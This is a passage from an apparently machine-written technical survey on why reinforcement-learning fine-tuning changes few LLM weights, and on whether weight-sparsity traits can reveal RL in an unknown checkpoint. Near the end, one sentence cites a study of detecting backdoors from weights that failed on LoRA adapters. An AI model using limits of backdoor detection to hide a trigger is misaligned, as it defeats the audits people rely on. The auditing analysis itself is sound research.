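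The differences in accuracy are modest. Training only the non-principal weights gave scores about 1.5 points higher than training only the principal weights at both checkpoints, and the combined set scored 0.9 and 1.5 points higher than a random set of the same size. No random set contained 50% of the weights, so it is unclear how much of the principal set's shortfall comes from having fewer weights to train. After 320 steps, the low-magnitude set scored slightly higher than the larger set that contained it, which suggests the scores vary by at least half a point for other reasons.

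Rounding could account for part of the ranking here too. The run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at which a large weight needs many steps in the same direction before its bf16 copy changes. Principal weights tend to be large, so training only those weights would slow changes to the model that generates the answers, even if their gradients were equally useful. Repeating the test with all calculations in 32 bits would show whether training only principal weights still does worse.

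### LoRA and PiSSA

PiSSA is a version of LoRA that trains the strongest directions of each weight matrix. In ordinary LoRA, the added product $BA$ starts at zero. PiSSA removes the top $r$ SVD components from the frozen matrix and uses them to initialize $B$ and $A$. Its inventors reported that it learned faster than LoRA and gave better results in SFT. Thinking Machines had suggested that such variants might also help reinforcement learning.

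Zhu and colleagues predicted the opposite, because PiSSA trains the directions that, according to their theory, reinforcement learning avoids. They compared PiSSA with LoRA on a 1.5B Qwen model, using ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, for 200 steps each, and repeated the comparison at rank 64 on a 3B Llama model. PiSSA gave no clear improvement over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier.

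PiSSA's lack of improvement in RL contrasts only weakly with SFT, where its advantage over LoRA is small. In SFT experiments by Liu and colleagues, PiSSA scored about one point higher than LoRA on arithmetic with an 8B Llama model and had no advantage with a 3B one.

The collapses at high learning rates are more striking, but they may come from larger steps. The change in the product after one step is approximately

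$$\Delta(BA) \approx (\Delta B)\,A + B\,(\Delta A)$$

LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so changing $A$ alone initially has no effect on the product $BA$. PiSSA initializes both matrices from the top singular components of the original weights, so changing either one changes the product, and their entries can be large. With Adam, the same learning rate can therefore move the product much further in PiSSA than in LoRA. Comparing the two methods at equal update size, rather than equal learning rate, would separate the effect of direction from the effect of step size.

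Later work on adapters draws on the theory but also complicates it. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GeoRA, a method whose developers agree that PiSSA's focus on principal directions can conflict with RLVR. The paper also cites a study in which MiLoRA's updates could drift towards the principal directions during training, even though MiLoRA starts its adapters in the weakest directions. An adapter's starting directions therefore don't determine where its update ends up, and accuracy alone can't show which directions PiSSA or LoRA used.

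## What makes updates sparse: the reward, the model's own samples or the learning rate

The learning rate has the strongest experimental support of the three. When Piskorz and colleagues raised it fivefold in a distillation experiment, the share of unchanged weights fell by about 30 percentage points. Replacing the student's own samples with a teacher's answers made little difference. A sparse reward isn't necessary, because on-policy distillation (OPD) uses no task reward and usually produces sparse updates. But the learning rate only sets the length of each step. The weights' final distance from their starting values also depends on the number of steps and how consistently those steps point in the same direction, which the training text or signal could affect.

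Each explanation makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict:

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Grading every token makes the update dense, even on the model's own samples |
| The model's own samples | Unfamiliar text makes the update dense, even at the same learning rate |
| Small learning rate | A higher rate makes the update dense, whatever the text or signal |

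### Training on familiar text

Mukherjee and colleagues conjectured that reinforcement-learning updates are sparse mainly because the training text is close to what the model would already write. They reasoned that a model needs to change little to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Reinforcement learning gets such text by sampling from the current model. Preference training uses fixed answers, but developers can make them nearly as likely by first running SFT on the same data.

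To test this, they looked for SFT on familiar text and DPO on unfamiliar text. If the loss function determined sparsity, the first should give a dense update and the second a sparse one. The results, at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, were the reverse:

| Model | Training | Text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT on its own filtered answers | familiar | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RAFT++ | familiar | 69.4% |
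| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO after SFT on similar data | familiar | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | unfamiliar | 7.7% |

The first row is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes many answers and then trains on the correct ones. RAFT++ repeats this cycle throughout training. The paper's text gives about 90.0% for the first row and 6.8% for Zephyr, which differ slightly from the figures in its table.

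The contrast is large, but the paper gives no learning rates or step counts for these runs, so familiar text may not be the only difference between them. Zephyr's developers also ran SFT before DPO, so if the comparison started from the pretrained model, the dense update in the Zephyr row could come from SFT.

Two other results fit the conjecture poorly. RAFT++ keeps drawing fresh samples from the current model, yet it changed about 31% of the weights, while a single round of filtering changed about 9%. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on the 8B Tulu model with two datasets. Training on the preference data made for Tulu changed 36.7% of the weights, while training on answers written by a different model changed 14.6%. The number of training steps may explain both results, but in that case the model's familiarity with the data isn't the main influence on them.

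### Why familiar text might produce smaller changes

Adam largely removes the effect of gradient size on weight updates, because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Small gradients are therefore a weaker explanation for sparse updates than they would be with plain gradient descent, where familiar text would move the weights much less than unfamiliar text. For example, if a model gives the next token a probability of 99%, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to that token's score is 0.01 in size. At a probability of 10%, it is 0.9.

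A better explanation under Adam is that the gradients cancel. If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the average gradient of their log-probability is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Individual answers still push the weights, but the pushes have no common direction. Keeping only the correct answers leaves a net push,

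$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. Policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward pushes the weights in the same direction for each prompt. The first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning is therefore very close to reinforcement learning, although the loss is the ordinary SFT loss. Its sparse update tells us little about SFT on familiar text that someone else wrote.

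When a model trains on text from another source, the updates are not guaranteed to cancel out. If a teacher always writes "therefore" where the student usually writes "so", every example pushes the student toward "therefore" until it writes that too. This would make updates larger even at the same learning rate.

### KL penalties, clipping and earlier SFT

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning needs an explicit restraint to produce a sparse update. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 Instruct model using a variant of GRPO, with and without the KL penalty. The share of weights left unchanged was almost the same, at 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They conclude that gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, also has little effect, but they give separate figures only for the KL penalty.

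The result for clipping is plausible because Adam already removes most differences in gradient size. SimPO also gives sparse updates, although it drops DPO's reference model and so its implicit KL penalty. Updates can also be sparse without SFT beforehand, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped it and 86.0% of its weights still didn't change.

### Distillation without a task reward

If sparse rewards caused sparse updates, OPD should change many more weights than RLVR, because its teacher scores every token. The table shows the available comparisons. To decide whether a weight had changed, Yu and colleagues used a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, while Shen and colleagues used 0.1% of each weight after conversion to bf16.

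| Starting model | Reference or teacher | SFT | OPD | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 26.6% | 83.0% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | JustRL | 29.0% | 69.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | NoisyRollout 7B for OPD | not tested | 66.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B for OPD | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |

In the first two rows, the RLVR models are DeepScaleR and JustRL, which also served as the OPD teachers and generated the answers for SFT. In the last row, SFT started from the pretrained model, while OPD and RLVR started from the finished SFT model.

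OPD produced a sparser update than RLVR in two of the four comparisons and a denser one in the other two. All four OPD updates left more than half the weights unchanged, so an update can be sparse without a sparse task reward. The teacher's update doesn't have to be sparse either, since JustRL's RLVR update was unusually dense and its student's update was still sparse.

The sparsity of OPD also varied little with the teacher or the part of the model. When Shen and colleagues changed the sizes of the teacher and student, replaced maths with code, or tried a mixture-of-experts teacher, between 48.6% and 57.1% of the weights stayed the same. In the 3B vision-language model, Yu and colleagues found that about 65% of the weights in the vision encoder and 67% in the language part were unchanged.

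The comparison between OPD and SFT is less informative than it looks, because the learning rate and run length could account for most of the difference. Yu and colleagues trained both from the same 1.5B model on the same maths prompts, but used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for three passes of SFT and $10^{-6}$ for one pass of OPD. Based on the batch sizes, SFT took about 2,800 optimiser steps and OPD about 530. If the steps were independent noise, these settings would make the SFT update roughly 14 times as large as the OPD update, allowing for the falling learning rate during SFT. The measured SFT update was 17 times as large with DeepScaleR as the teacher and 6 times as large with JustRL.

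Shen and colleagues' comparison of OPD and RLVR is better controlled. The two runs shared a starting checkpoint, a learning rate and a set of maths prompts. OPD changed 48.4% of the weights in 299 training steps, while RLVR changed 22.8% in 1,023. With equal learning rates, we would expect the shorter run to change fewer weights, so the training signal or another setting must have mattered. A teacher that grades every token might push the weights more consistently than a reward for the whole answer. But the batch sizes also differed, at 64 for OPD and 512 for RLVR, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal either.

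### Sparsity and the size of the update

Across the thirteen pairs of checkpoints that Yu and colleagues measured, larger updates almost always changed a larger share of the weights, whatever the training method. This suggests that the method affects sparsity mainly through the overall size of the update.

A rough calculation shows how much update size alone can explain. It keeps the earlier assumptions of normally distributed weights and random moves of one typical size, but matches that size to the measured norm of the update after rounding to bf16. The calculation doesn't use the training method, yet it comes close for all six updates to the 1.5B model:

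| Training | Update size, relative to the weights | Unchanged, predicted | Unchanged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPD from DeepScaleR | 0.049% | 84% | 83.0% |
| RLVR, DeepScaleR | 0.073% | 79% | 77.9% |
| OPD from JustRL | 0.117% | 72% | 69.8% |
| RLVR, JustRL | 0.497% | 34% | 34.7% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.719% | 24% | 29.0% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.828% | 21% | 26.6% |

The sparsity of the reinforcement-learning updates matches the prediction, but it would have been higher than predicted if training had concentrated the same total movement in a few weights. The only updates noticeably sparser than predicted are the two from SFT, and the difference is just about five points.

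The size of the update depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, and how consistently the steps point in the same direction. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight typically moves about 0.00003 if the steps are independent and about 0.001 if they all point the same way. A change of 0.00003 would leave most weights unchanged in bf16, while a change of 0.001 would alter nearly all of them. Two runs with the same learning rate and length can therefore differ greatly in sparsity if one has much more consistent gradients.

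### Learning rates of the public checkpoints

Piskorz and colleagues collected the learning rates used to train the public checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The table lists these rates alongside the share of weights that were unchanged at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$.

| Model after the stage | Method | Learning rate | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 7B SFT | SFT | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6% to 15% |
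| Tulu 3 8B SFT | SFT | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 6% to 15% |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | SFT | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 6% to 15% |
| Mistral ORPO beta | ORPO | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B SimPO | SimPO | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 86.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | GRPO | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 68.5% |
| Eurus 7B KTO | KTO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 96.0% |
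| Tulu 3 70B DPO | DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 95.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | DPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B KTO | KTO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 81.2% |
| Eurus-2 7B PRIME | PRIME | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | not listed | 86.0% |

The median learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the other methods. Three models had both an SFT and a reinforcement-learning stage, and the SFT learning rate was 4 times the reinforcement-learning rate for the 70B Tulu model, 10 times for the 8B Tulu model and 40 times for Eurus-2. Comparing the two stages in these models therefore also compares high and low learning rates.

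But the learning rate alone doesn't explain which checkpoints have sparse updates. ORPO used a higher rate than either Tulu SFT stage, yet it left 76.9% of the weights unchanged. The familiar-text explanation also fits ORPO poorly, because its developers started from the pretrained Mistral model without a separate SFT stage. A short run or less consistent gradients could explain the result.

The learning rate explains only part of the difference in sparsity between the SFT and DPO stages of the 70B Tulu model. By the same calculation as before, the weights would have to move at least 20 times as far in SFT as in DPO to produce that difference, but the learning rate was only 4 times as high. Making up the remaining factor of five would take about 25 times as many steps if the steps were independent, or 5 times as many if they all pointed the same way. More consistent gradients during SFT would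 reduce the number of extra steps needed.

### Varying the learning rate and the text separately

Piskorz and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether a model's own samples make updates sparse. They trained small student models to match larger teachers and varied three choices independently:

- **Source of the text.** Either the student or the teacher wrote the answers.
- **Direction of the KL divergence.** Forward KL mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher finds likely. Reverse KL mainly penalises it for favouring tokens the teacher finds unlikely.
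- **Learning rate.** They used $10^{-5}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

Methods usually pair the student's samples with reverse KL and the teacher's answers with forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues could vary the samples and the KL direction independently because they compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the one that appeared in the answer.

The main experiments used 1B Llama 3.2 students and 8B Llama 3.1 teachers. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, in which the model combines three numbers to reach a target. Piskorz and colleagues fully fine-tuned the student for 150 steps in each run, with 32 prompts per step, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than $10^{-6}$.

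Across both sources of text and both directions of KL, between 85.3% and 89.6% of the weights stayed the same at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with only 51.9% to 60.0% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers gave an update at least as sparse as training on the student's own. On the student's samples, reverse KL generally gave a somewhat sparser update than forward KL, but this effect was smaller than that of the learning rate.

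Piskorz and colleagues then tried more learning rates on Countdown, from $10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Sparsity fell roughly linearly as the learning rate rose, and the trends were similar for both sources of text.

They also mixed the two sources gradually. At each token, they sampled from

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\; \pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token $v$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary student samples, $\lambda = -1$ gives teacher samples, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. They went as far as $-2$ and $2$, with safeguards against nonsense, to exaggerate each model's preferences. At $-2$, the text favoured tokens that the teacher found plausible but the student did not. If unfamiliar text made updates dense, sparsity should have fallen clearly towards that end, but it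 changed only modestly.

The models with sparser updates learned about as much as the others. With forward KL, average accuracy was between 71% and 73% at both learning rates and for both sources of text. The higher rate mainly damaged other skills, lowering average scores on seven unrelated tests by 11.2 to 14.0 points. At the lower rate, those averages changed by at most 1.3 points.

The learning rate remained the main influence on sparsity in several further checks:

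- removing gradient clipping
- estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens
- lowering the tolerance to $10^{-8}$
- repeating the experiments with 1.5B Qwen2.5 students
- training on maths problems with longer answers for up to 1,000 steps, where 92% to 93% of weights stayed the same at the lower rate and 63% to 70% at the higher one

### How far the distillation results extend

Piskorz and colleagues also trained the distilled Countdown students with RLVR for 300 steps, but reported the rewards, not the sparsity of the updates, so their results don't show how a sparse reward affects sparsity. The students had at most 1.5 billion weights, and answers in the main tasks averaged only about 94 to 135 tokens. The distillation learning rates were 10 to 60 times the $10^{-6}$ typical of reinforcement learning.

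The student didn't always assign high probability to its own samples, either. With forward KL on the science and medical tasks, it briefly wrote almost random text after about 10 to 20 steps, then recovered. Training on the student's own samples with forward KL is therefore a better test of on-policy training than of training on high-probability text. The mixing experiment partly addresses this problem, because sparsity changed little with reverse KL too.

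Whether the training software recorded small steps matters more. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one full step is ten times the tolerance, so this many 32-bit weights could hardly have stayed within it. The high sparsity must come mostly from rounding, whose effect depends on how the optimiser stores the weights. The table compares the observed sparsity with rough predictions for two setups, based on the same distribution of weight sizes as before.

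| Learning rate | Predicted with 32-bit master weights | Predicted with bf16 weights only | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | about 28% | about 85% | 85.3% to 89.6% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 6% | about 44% | 51.9% to 60.0% |

The first prediction assumes that 150 independent steps accumulate in 32-bit precision. The second assumes that a weight changes only if it is small enough for a single step to alter it. The observed values are much closer to the second, which suggests that the optimiser stored the weights only in bf16. Alternatively, large gradients early in training could have made Adam's later steps much shorter, which would increase sparsity even with 32-bit master weights.

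If the weights were stored only in bf16, the experiment would favour the learning rate as an explanation, because rounding would discard small steps however consistent they were. With master weights, consistent steps could add up, which is how unfamiliar text might make an update denser. Repeating the study with master weights and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would show whether its conclusions hold for typical reinforcement learning.

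Yu and colleagues' SFT run on JustRL's answers also shows that the learning rate alone doesn't determine sparsity. With a peak rate of $10^{-5}$, only 43.1% of the model's weights were unchanged after 400 steps, and 29.0% by the end. Both figures are far below the 92% to 93% that Piskorz and colleagues found at the same rate with another 1.5B Qwen model.

### SFT and reinforcement learning at the same learning rate

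A direct test would compare SFT with RLVR at the same learning rate, for the same number of steps, and also at the same update size. No known published comparison does all of this and reports sparsity.

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning using the same learning rate and amount of data, for one epoch each. SFT still changed the weights much more, so the learning rate can't be the only reason SFT usually makes larger updates. Randomly discarding up to half of the SFT update lowered accuracy only from 29.3% to 28.4%, while the same treatment made the reinforcement-learning model clearly worse. Much of the extra weight change in SFT may therefore contribute little to the task.

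More consistent gradients are a likely reason that SFT moves the weights further than RL. In *Do We Need Adam?*, gradients kept a steady direction during SFT but not during GRPO at the same learning rate. If this difference lasted for most of a run, SFT would move the weights much further in the same number of steps and visibly change more of them.

The update sizes in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* are also consistent with such an effect. The average update norm was about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT, which is nearly 250 times larger. About 20% of weights changed by more than $10^{-5}$ under reinforcement learning, compared with 93% under SFT. Learning rates for the two methods commonly differ by a factor of 10 to 80. A gap in that range would explain only part of the difference in update size, and the rest would come from longer training or more consistent steps in SFT.

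A matched experiment should be feasible because SFT and reinforcement learning work at overlapping learning rates. The Tulu developers ran SFT at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and reinforcement learning remained stable up to about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. Researchers could train one model with SFT, OPD and RLVR at the same rate in this range, with the same prompts, batch size and number of steps, and keep 32-bit master weights in each run. If the same teacher wrote the SFT answers and graded the OPD samples, it would be easier to separate the effect of the text from that of the reward.

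## How well these traits identify reinforcement learning in an unknown checkpoint

The traits can show that a training stage moved a model's weights only a short distance, but they don't reliably identify the stage as reinforcement learning, because some reinforcement-learning runs lack them and several other methods produce them. Nobody appears to have published a blinded test of how often either happens.

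Suppose an examiner has the weights of a finished model and a statement from its developer that no reinforcement learning went into it. The examiner subtracts an earlier checkpoint, finds that 80% of the bf16 weights are the same, and suspects that the statement is false. That suspicion depends on four premises:

1. The earlier checkpoint is the one from which the suspected stage started.
2. Reinforcement learning nearly always leaves the trait.
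3. Other kinds of training rarely leave it.
4. The trait survives whatever the developer did to the weights before release.

The examiner also needs to know whether the statement covers DPO, which only some researchers count as reinforcement learning. Distillation is harder to classify. Yu and colleagues list several recent models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developers trained separate experts for different subjects and then combined them into one model using on-policy distillation (OPD). If reinforcement learning produced the experts, it shaped the final model's behaviour, even if the released weights were never trained on a reward.

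### Finding the right starting checkpoint

An examiner who doubts a developer's account of the training may also doubt its account of the starting model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) offers a partial check, a score for shared ancestry that compares the internal structure of two sets of weights and needs no data. On small residual networks and GPT-2 models, the score separated a model's fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independently trained models. It also classed distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, which is correct for the weights but means that the score can't reveal reinforcement learning in a teacher. The score also doesn't show which of two related models came first.

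Knowing the right family isn't enough, because a dense stage hides a sparse one. In the 8B Qwen3 runs of Shen and colleagues, SFT left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, and RLVR then left 77.2% unchanged. If the two stages changed weights independently, the share that stayed the same through both would be

$$0.081 \times 0.772 \approx 0.063$$

An examiner who had only the pretrained and final models would therefore see about 6% of the weights unchanged. SFT alone would have left 8.1% unchanged, but public SFT stages vary by much more than two percentage points, so the examiner could not tell from this figure whether reinforcement learning had taken place.

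Assuming that the two stages change weights independently makes little difference here. Large weights tend to stay the same in both stages, which would raise the share of weights unchanged after both. But even if reinforcement learning changed none of the weights that SFT left unchanged, that share would be only 8.1%, plus the few weights that happened to return to their original values. For Klear-Reasoner 8B, whose SFT stage left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, the combined share would be about 0.4%.

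Measures based on singular values have the same problem. DeepScaleR's reinforcement-learning update, for example, was about an eleventh as large as the update from SFT on its answers. If a developer ran two stages in succession, with updates of these sizes in unrelated directions, reinforcement learning would supply less than 1% of the energy in the combined update, and its low stable rank would barely affect the stable rank of the whole.

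Measuring the sparsity and rank of an update requires the checkpoint from immediately before the suspected reinforcement-learning stage, which often only the developer has. Subtracting a different model from the same family can make a sparse update look dense.

### Published misses and false alarms

Even with the right checkpoint, sparsity does not always identify reinforcement learning correctly. The table lists published results in which reinforcement learning changed most of a model's weights or another training method left most of them unchanged.

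| Error | Training stage | Weights unchanged | Tolerance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | JustRL 1.5B, GRPO | 34.7% | $10^{-5}$ | Yu and colleagues |
| Miss | GPG 7B, policy gradient | 46.5% | $10^{-5}$ | Wu and colleagues |
| Miss | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on unfamiliar data | 6.8% | $10^{-5}$ | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Miss | Zephyr 7B beta, DPO on unfamiliar data | 7.7% | $10^{-5}$ | Mukherjee and colleagues |
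| False alarm | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, SFT on its own filtered answers | 91.2% | $10^{-5}$ | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| False alarm | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, RAFT++ | 69.4% | $10^{-5}$ | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| False alarm | MiniMath 1.5B, SFT | 60.4% | $10^{-5}$ | Wu and colleagues |
| False alarm | seven OPD stages, 1B to 7B | 63.7% to 83.0% | $10^{-5}$ | Yu and colleagues |
| False alarm | seven OPD runs, 4B to 14B | 48.6% to 57.1% | 0.1% of the weight | Shen and colleagues |
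| False alarm | 1B students, distillation at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ | 85.3% to 89.6% | $10^{-6}$ | Piskorz and colleagues |

The two DPO rows count as misses only if the developer's statement covers preference training. The OPD rows count as false alarms only if the statement doesn't cover OPD. SFT on filtered answers is close to reinforcement learning, so it is a less clear false alarm. The clearest false alarms are the distillation runs of Piskorz and colleagues, because half of them trained on answers written by the teacher and their updates were at least as sparse as those of the other half.

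The different tolerances don't explain the false alarms. A weight that moved by less than $10^{-6}$ also moved by less than $10^{-5}$, so Piskorz and colleagues' student models would look at least as sparse under the looser rule. Shen and colleagues' figures, which in effect count weights that are exactly equal in bf16, would also show at least as much sparsity under that rule.

Moving the cut-off only exchanges one kind of error for another. With a cut-off of 50%, every miss in the table remains, and so does nearly every false alarm. Raising it to 65% would stop the false alarms on MiniMath and the runs of Shen and colleagues, but not those on SFT on filtered answers, RAFT++, the low-rate distillation runs or six of the seven OPD stages that Yu and colleagues measured. Lowering it to 30% would catch JustRL and GPG but also flag almost any light SFT.

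Sparsity identifies reinforcement learning much better on the public checkpoints that researchers most often compare. Wu and colleagues measured six SFT stages and seven reinforcement-learning stages. The reinforcement-learning update was sparser in 41 of the 42 possible pairings, with GPG against MiniMath the only exception. But most of those SFT stages changed more than three quarters of the weights, which made them easy to tell apart from reinforcement learning.

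The thirteen training stages studied by Yu and colleagues are harder to classify. A cut-off of 50% would flag two of the three RLVR stages and none of the three SFT and offline distillation stages, but it would also flag all seven OPD stages. An error rate therefore means little without a list of the other training methods the examiner has to rule out.

A large, dense change across a single stage is somewhat better evidence against RLVR than a small, sparse change is for it. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, which makes it difficult for a developer to produce a very large update this way. But a developer can produce a small update with SFT by training briefly at a low rate. Large, dense changes don't rule out RLVR, however, because JustRL shows that its updates can come close to those of ordinary SFT in both size and density.

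### Adding rank and direction

An examiner could also check the other traits. Stable rank would have identified JustRL as trained with reinforcement learning, but overlap with the principal weights would not have. Neither measure would have ruled out reinforcement learning for the OPD students, which looked much like typical RLVR models on both.

A low stable rank may also reflect the training settings more than what the model learned. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* trained a small Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which removes any consistent preference from the data. Both updates had a norm of 1.37, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055 on the paper's normalised scale. An SFT run had a higher stable rank of 0.096, but it used four times the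 learning rate and about three times as many steps.

The direction of an update might be more promising, because it depends more on the training data. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* compared LoRA updates from several methods. Three methods, which either included wrong answers, discarded them or weighted them by reward, gave almost identical directions, with cosines of at least 0.97. The update from GRPO on a fixed set of answers had a cosine of 0.73 with the SFT update. When GRPO used fresh samples from the model, almost the whole update was orthogonal to SFT's.

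That contrast is hard to use on an unknown model. The examiner would need an SFT run on matching data for comparison. Ordinary full fine-tuning runs on different text are already nearly orthogonal to each other, so a cosine near zero would be expected for almost any unrelated stage. Reward-weighted training on stored answers can also look just like SFT, because the two change the weights in nearly the same direction.

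### Agents and preference-trained models

The traits are even less useful for identifying what reinforcement learning taught a model. Zhu and colleagues repeated their tests on six agents, which are models trained to act over many steps and often to use tools. Three learned web research, deep search and software engineering, one learned to plan for other components, and two learned to shop on a simulated website and to carry out household tasks in a text-based game. They also tested two Llama 3 models trained on preference pairs to follow instructions, one with DPO and one with SimPO.

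As in the maths models, the singular values of all eight models hardly changed, their strongest directions turned only slightly, and their visible changes mostly missed the principal weights. An examiner couldn't tell from these traits whether the developer had rewarded a model for fixing software, buying products or giving answers that people liked. Zhu and colleagues included no agents trained with SFT for comparison, so the results also don't show that the traits distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT in agents.

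These traits can lead someone to mistake a model trained with OPD for one trained with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues' household agent and a 7B agent that Yu and colleagues measured both started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and learned the same game, ALFWorld, but the first was trained with reinforcement learning and the second with OPD. Yu and colleagues found that 81.4% of the second model's weights were unchanged and that its changes also avoided the principal weights.

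An examiner cannot assume that reinforcement learning always makes sparse changes in agents. Hu and colleagues found that single weight transfers were about as sparse in agent training as in ordinary GRPO, but Wu and colleagues note that agents in an earlier model-merging study had relatively dense updates, similar to those from SFT. The two findings are compatible because small differences between single steps can add up over a run.

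The amount of weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared how much training changed the weights and the behaviour in ten runs that included GRPO, SFT and DPO. The correlation was 0.54, which was not statistically significant with so few runs. Ranking the runs by weight change would have put both SFT controls above both DPO runs. The paper recommends that audits include evidence from the model's behaviour or from experiments on its internals.

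### Changes before release

Developers sometimes merge a LoRA adapter into a model before releasing it. The merged update is low-rank whichever method trained the adapter, so a test that works for full fine-tuning may fail here. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports a similar failure on a different weight-reading task. Its method could find the kind of backdoor it was designed for in full fine-tunes of a small model, but it found none in a LoRA adapter.

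The examiner can mostly correct for a 32-bit release by converting both checkpoints to bf16. They cannot correct for a release in a format coarser than bf16, because rounding has already discarded small changes, including those from light SFT.

Later training is a more serious problem, because a dense update made after reinforcement learning hides the earlier sparse one, as earlier SFT does. Averaging the weights with those of another model has a similar effect. The absence of these traits in a released model is therefore very weak evidence that it never underwent reinforcement learning.

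### From a positive test to a probability

How much a positive result should change the examiner's mind depends on how often the test flags each kind of model. Bayes' rule gives the relation, with $+$ for a positive result:

$$\frac{P(\text{RL} \mid +)}{P(\text{no RL} \mid +)} = \frac{P(\text{RL})}{P(\text{no RL})} \times \frac{P(+ \mid \text{RL})}{P(+ \mid \text{no RL})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

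Nobody knows the detection and false-positive rates of a test based on these traits for real models, so this example uses invented ones. If the test detects 95% of reinforcement-learning stages and wrongly flags 5% of other stages, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the probability of reinforcement learning was 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 95%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the stages without reinforcement learning are of a kind that always triggers the test, such as OPD or SFT at a low learning rate. The false-alarm rate becomes

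$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.2875$$

and the probability after a positive result falls to $0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2875)$, or about 77%. The test is no worse at detecting reinforcement learning than before. Only the mix of alternatives has changed.

The third row below also assumes that half of the reinforcement-learning stages are masked by a dense SFT stage that the examiner can't separate out, so the test flags only 5% of the masked stages.

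| Invented case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives rarely trigger the test | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| A quarter of alternatives always trigger it | 95% | 28.75% | 77% | 7% |
| Half of the reinforcement-learning stages are also masked | 50% | 28.75% | 63% | 41% |

In the last case, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%, so it gives the developer's statement little support. The final probability also depends on the starting one. If the examiner gave reinforcement learning a 10% chance before the test, a positive result in the second case would raise that chance to only 27%.

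Sparsity, low spectral drift and low overlap with the principal weights all tend to follow from a small update, so finding all three is weaker evidence of reinforcement learning than finding three independent traits. In the second case, the likelihood ratio for one trait is about 3.3, which gives a 77% probability of reinforcement learning. If a small update is the only reason for all three traits, they count as one piece of evidence and the probability stays at 77%. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying three such ratios to get 36, which would raise the probability to 97%.

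### Classifiers that read training from weights

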